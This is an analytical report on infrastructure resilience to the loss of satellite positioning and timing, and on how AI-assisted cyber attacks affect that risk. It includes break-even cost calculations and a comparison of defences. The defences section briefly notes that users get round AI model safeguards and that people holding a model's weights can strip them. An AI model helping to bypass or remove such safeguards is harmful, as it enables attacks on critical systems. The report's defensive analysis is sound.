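Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the risk from AI-assisted cyber attacks into four factors:

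expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

AI can raise the first three, which together set how often attacks succeed. Dependence on satellites mainly affects the fourth.

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten groups each make two attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs £50 million. The expected harm is £10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 15, the attempts to four each and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to £60 million a year. Better clocks and fallbacks that halve the damage from each success would save £5 million a year without AI and £30 million with it. Reducing dependence is therefore worth more if AI helps attackers a lot, but it still helps if AI does not. The same clocks also work during a solar storm or a satellite fault.

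AI may increase the consequences of attacks as well as their likelihood, because it may help attackers reach larger or better-defended victims. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and found that AI systems available in 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven, with no single factor responsible for most of the rise. They drew their estimates from experts and from language models playing the part of experts, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. But how much a victim depends on satellite timing still limits what an attacker can achieve through it. For example, corrupting a power company's clocks does not stop the power if the company can run without precise time.

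In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of an AI model's abilities predict risk poorly on their own. They propose also measuring how exposed a country is, how well it could cope with a shock, and how well it is preparing for future ones. When they tried this on Australia, they could not say whether the country was resilient enough because there was no agreed standard to compare it with. Resilience to the loss of satellite timing is easier to assess, because an operator can compare how long its clocks would stay accurate enough without satellite signals with the length of outage it wants to survive.

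Shostack recommends that individual organisations first look for where they depend on satellite navigation and timing, then work out the worst that could happen if location or time were jammed or spoofed. They should consider how likely that is only when they choose defences. This order makes sense because people who start with likelihood may dismiss the threat before they discover that their equipment uses GPS. The analysis should take up to an hour for each product, and it often benefits from staff who have seen the equipment fail.

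### How likely an outage must be to justify the cost

Planners can't measure the probability of a long outage, but they can calculate how high it would have to be for a defence to pay for itself:

break-even probability = cost per year ÷ (loss from an outage × share of the loss avoided)

Britain's programme of £450 million over five years costs £90 million a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it would avoid half of the £7.64 billion that London Economics expected a seven-day outage to cost:

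£90 million ÷ (£7,640 million × 0.5) ≈ 2.4% a year

The programme would then pay for itself if such an outage happened about once in 42 years. For a 24-hour outage costing £1.42 billion, the break-even rate is about once in eight years, or a 13% chance each year. The UK government published both loss estimates alongside its 2023 framework, but the assumption that the programme would avoid half the loss is invented. The table shows how the results change with other assumptions.

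| Assumption | Seven-day outage | 24-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.4% a year | 13% a year |
| Equipment lasts 15 years with no running costs | 0.8% | 4% |
| Loss is half as large | 4.7% | 25% |
| Programme avoids only a tenth of the loss | 12% | 63% |

The share of the loss avoided is probably the weakest assumption. London Economics expected most of the damage to fall on emergency services, roads and ports, which mainly need positioning, and expected no loss in finance or telecoms, which mainly need timing. Yet more than 60% of the British funding with a published purpose goes to the National Timing Centre. If London Economics is right about where the losses would fall, this programme would avoid much less than half of them. But if it underestimated the damage to phone networks, which seems likely now that 5G is widespread, the timing centre would also prevent losses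 not counted in the £7.64 billion.

The risk register's rating for technical failure is at most about 0.2% a year, less than a tenth of the break-even figure. Severe space weather is more likely, at roughly 1–5.6% a year according to the government estimate reported by the National Audit Office. The register's rating for deliberate disruption of space systems works out at about 2.5–13% a year.

Many of those events would not stop satellite navigation for a week. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the severe storms and a tenth of the attacks did (both shares are invented). With technical failures included, the total chance of a week-long outage would be about 0.6–3.4% a year. The break-even figure of 2.4% is in the upper part of that range. About 60% of the total comes from storms and faults, which AI doesn't affect. If AI tripled the contribution from attacks, which is also an invented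 figure, the total would rise to about 1.1–6.1%. AI-enabled attacks could therefore justify a backup in a close case, but much of the reason for having one would exist without AI.

### RAND's higher threshold

In a similar exercise in 2021, Mason and colleagues at RAND asked what someone would have to believe to reject their conclusion that a backup for GPS was hard to justify. They found that nationwide outages averaging about one day a year would justify a cheap system that supplied only time. A more expensive system that also supplied position would be justified only if outages were much more frequent, longer or more damaging than the researchers thought credible.

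One day a year is about eight times the 13% in the British example, mainly because Mason and colleagues counted only the losses a particular backup could prevent. They estimated that a timing backup would save $54 million in a three-day solar storm, or $18 million a day, which is about 2% of their estimate for the total daily cost of losing GPS. If the British programme also avoided only 2% of the loss, it would need more than three 24-hour outages a year to break even.

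That result depends heavily on Mason and colleagues' assumption that telecoms would lose nothing. O'Connor and colleagues' middle estimate of the loss to mobile networks was $40 million on the first day of an outage. If the backup prevented that whole loss, the savings would rise from $18 million to $58 million a day, and one day of outage every three years would be enough. The savings would be greater in a longer outage.

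RAND's thresholds for local jamming are less useful because they are inconsistent. One passage gives more than a hundred attacks a decade as the number needed to match the cost of the cheaper systems, another gives about twenty a decade, and a third gives at least several score a year. The study found no such attacks on American cities up to that time, so its conclusion was the same at any of these thresholds.

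Mason and colleagues supported some cheaper measures. They wanted the government to share more information about disruptions, and suggested letting state and local authorities fine people who use jammers, a power only the federal communications regulator had. They also considered a timing-only backup close to cost-effective. 5G has made accurate timing more important, so the case for that backup is stronger now than in 2021.

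### Comparing the defences

Defenders can try to make AI models harder to misuse, protect the computers that an attacker might break into, help users manage without satellites, or build a national backup. These protect against different things:

| Defence | Helps against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI models | Misuse of protected models; harmful actions by AI systems themselves | Most jamming and spoofing, satellite faults, solar storms, unprotected models |
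| Secure infrastructure software | Intrusion by people or AI; some bad satellite data | Jamming, solar storms |
| User fallbacks | Loss of signal from any cause | Outages longer than the fallback can last |
| National backups | Long or widespread loss of satellite signals | Users without suitable receivers; faults in the backup itself |

**Safeguards on AI models** can stop an attack before it reaches any victim, and they protect hospitals and banks as well as timing equipment. They are the only one of the four that deals directly with an AI system's behaviour. But *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons not to rely on them alone: some developers release models without safeguards, users find ways around them, and thieves could steal a model. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, may be able to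 remove its safeguards cheaply.

As training gets cheaper, more organisations will be able to train a dangerous model, and governments will find it harder to supervise them all. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

The evidence that AI developers' safeguards work is mixed, as the tests of Mythos 5 showed. An infrastructure operator can add its own protection by limiting what an AI agent's account can change. These limits work even if the developer's safeguards fail.

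Secure software protects against both human intruders and AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists other measures that do so, such as dividing networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others, and keeping offline backups for rebuilding damaged systems. It describes procedures for responding to cyber attacks as relatively mature, but found little evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related threats.

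AI can also help defenders. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled attempts to exploit one in 2025. Attackers can use the same ability, so much depends on who finds a flaw first. Bernardi and colleagues suggest giving defenders access to the most capable models before similar abilities become widely available. Early access helps only if operators install the resulting fixes, which is a particular problem for timing receivers that run unattended for years.

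Better receiver software would also have prevented some accidents, such as the clock errors of January 2016 and the airline receiver failures of 2025. Operators can therefore justify testing how their receivers respond to bad data even if they don't expect an attack.

**User fallbacks** have the best practical record, in the air and at the port of Incheon during the North Korean jamming. Mason and colleagues estimated that local holdover clocks would save $54 million in a three-day storm, the same as a national timing service. Each site has its own clock, so one breakdown doesn't affect them all. However, these estimates assume that companies don't discard their old backups to save money.

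National backups become more valuable as an outage lengthens and local clocks drift. They can also serve many users who would not buy a very good clock themselves. The Cabinet Office lists ground-based navigation and timing, cyber security and interference detection among measures that could reduce harm from an attack on space systems. Engineers have tested the ground-based technology, but no country has had to rely on it through a nationwide outage lasting weeks. Mason and colleagues reasonably warn that anyone who assumes an enemy could attack GPS must also assume that the same enemy might attack the backup.

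Infrastructure operators should start with fallbacks and software, because these cover the most common problems and operators can install them without waiting for a national programme. The case for a national time source is strongest where local clocks can't keep accurate time through the outage that planners expect. Safeguards on AI models mostly don't compete with these measures for money, since AI developers pay for much of the work. Those safeguards can't replace backup clocks, which in turn do little to prevent other threats such as ransomware.

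### Should satellite navigation come before power or water?

A defence can pay for itself without being the best use of the money. In the UK government's 2026 guide, failure of the water supply has a catastrophic impact rating and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. The technical loss of PNT has a lower impact rating and a likelihood of 0.2–1%. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from a professional body for business continuity, identifies water failure and a pandemic as the most severe risks in the new register.

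A national power failure is unlikely, but the government rates its impact as catastrophic because water, sewage, fuel and communications would quickly fail too. A timing backup is also only useful while the equipment that relies on it has power. If a phone mast's battery lasts four hours, a clock that stays accurate for three weeks won't keep the mast working through a long power cut. Mason and colleagues accept a similar argument about solar storms, which could do more harm by damaging the grid than by disrupting GPS. They cite a European study that recommended dealing with the grid first.

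The usual reply is that losing satellite navigation would disrupt many sectors at once, as in the Cabinet Office's scenario. A water company's repairs may depend on a phone network, whose masts may depend on satellite time. In an article on positioning, navigation and timing (PNT) for the EIS Council, which works on preparing for major infrastructure failures, Organek advises emergency planners to treat electricity, communications and PNT as closely dependent on one another.

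A good recovery plan can fail when one sector depends on another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, but flights remained delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail. An ambulance service with excellent maps could have a similar problem if callers couldn't reach it.

This is a good reason to include PNT in every sector's plans, but it only weakly supports putting PNT ahead of electricity, since a power failure also affects many sectors and generally does more damage. Inside GNSS argues instead that some consequences of a long PNT outage, such as the collapse of a government or coercion by a foreign power, have no meaningful price. That is also true of a long power failure, so it doesn't help decide which to put first.

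The better argument for PNT is that some of the remedies are cheap and nobody has a strong reason to pay for them. Planners should compare how much risk the next pound removes, which may be quite different from the size of the whole risk. Suppose that £10 million would reduce an expected loss of £1 billion in the water sector by 1%, or reduce a £100 million expected loss from satellite failure by 20%. The first saves £10 million and the second saves £20 million, even though water is the larger risk. (These figures are invented, and nobody has published a comparison like this for Britain.)

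Finding hidden dependence, testing receivers and making sure a mast's clock can keep accurate time for as long as its battery lasts probably pass this test. A large national positioning system has to meet a much higher standard, particularly if its users would also need to buy new equipment. The British government says it prepares for consequences that many risks share, whatever their cause. Under that approach, it could require a phone company to keep its network running for a set time without mains power or satellite signals, and let the company decide which weakness to fix first.

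### How much to publish about weaknesses

Publishing information about weaknesses helps operators find dependence they didn't know about and lets outsiders check whether a government is preparing properly. But a detailed list of weak points could help an attacker choose a target. AI probably increases that danger, because a model can search and combine scattered documents much faster than a person. Spreading the details across separate public reports therefore offers less protection than it used to.

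The British government tries to publish most of what planners need without the most sensitive details. According to its guide, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is "transparent by default", though it omits some highly sensitive areas. In an earlier edition, the government said it had left information out only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality.

Registers can be useful without naming sites because most readers need to plan for the consequences of a failure. A hospital needs to know that its phones might fail for two days, but the location of the vulnerable mast would not change its plan. The mast's owner does need the location, and the government can share it privately. Sector-level findings also stay useful for longer than site-level ones, since companies replace equipment and move sites. Descriptions of defences can leave out exact locations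 too. British officials' slides in *Resilient PNT* show how a planned timing network would work using a map with the note "exact locations not shown".

Secrecy makes less sense once a problem is fixed. Detailed accounts of the 2016 GPS error and the 2019 Galileo outage help manufacturers and operators avoid repeating them. For a software flaw that still exists, the usual practice is to tell the manufacturer privately and publish after users have had time to install the fix. Shostack recommends that companies record their analysis of GPS threats and prepare a version for customers, which gives buyers something to compare without exposing every detail.

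Private information-sharing will not always be enough. Mason and colleagues expect a company to act on a warning if it would bear most of the damage, but support regulation where the losses would fall on others. A regulator can require a minimum holdover time and publish how many companies meet it without identifying any site.

Governments could also explain their headline figures more fully. Planners would benefit far more than attackers if the British government published how it defined dependence for its 97% figure, and what share of each sector could keep working for a day or a week without satellites.
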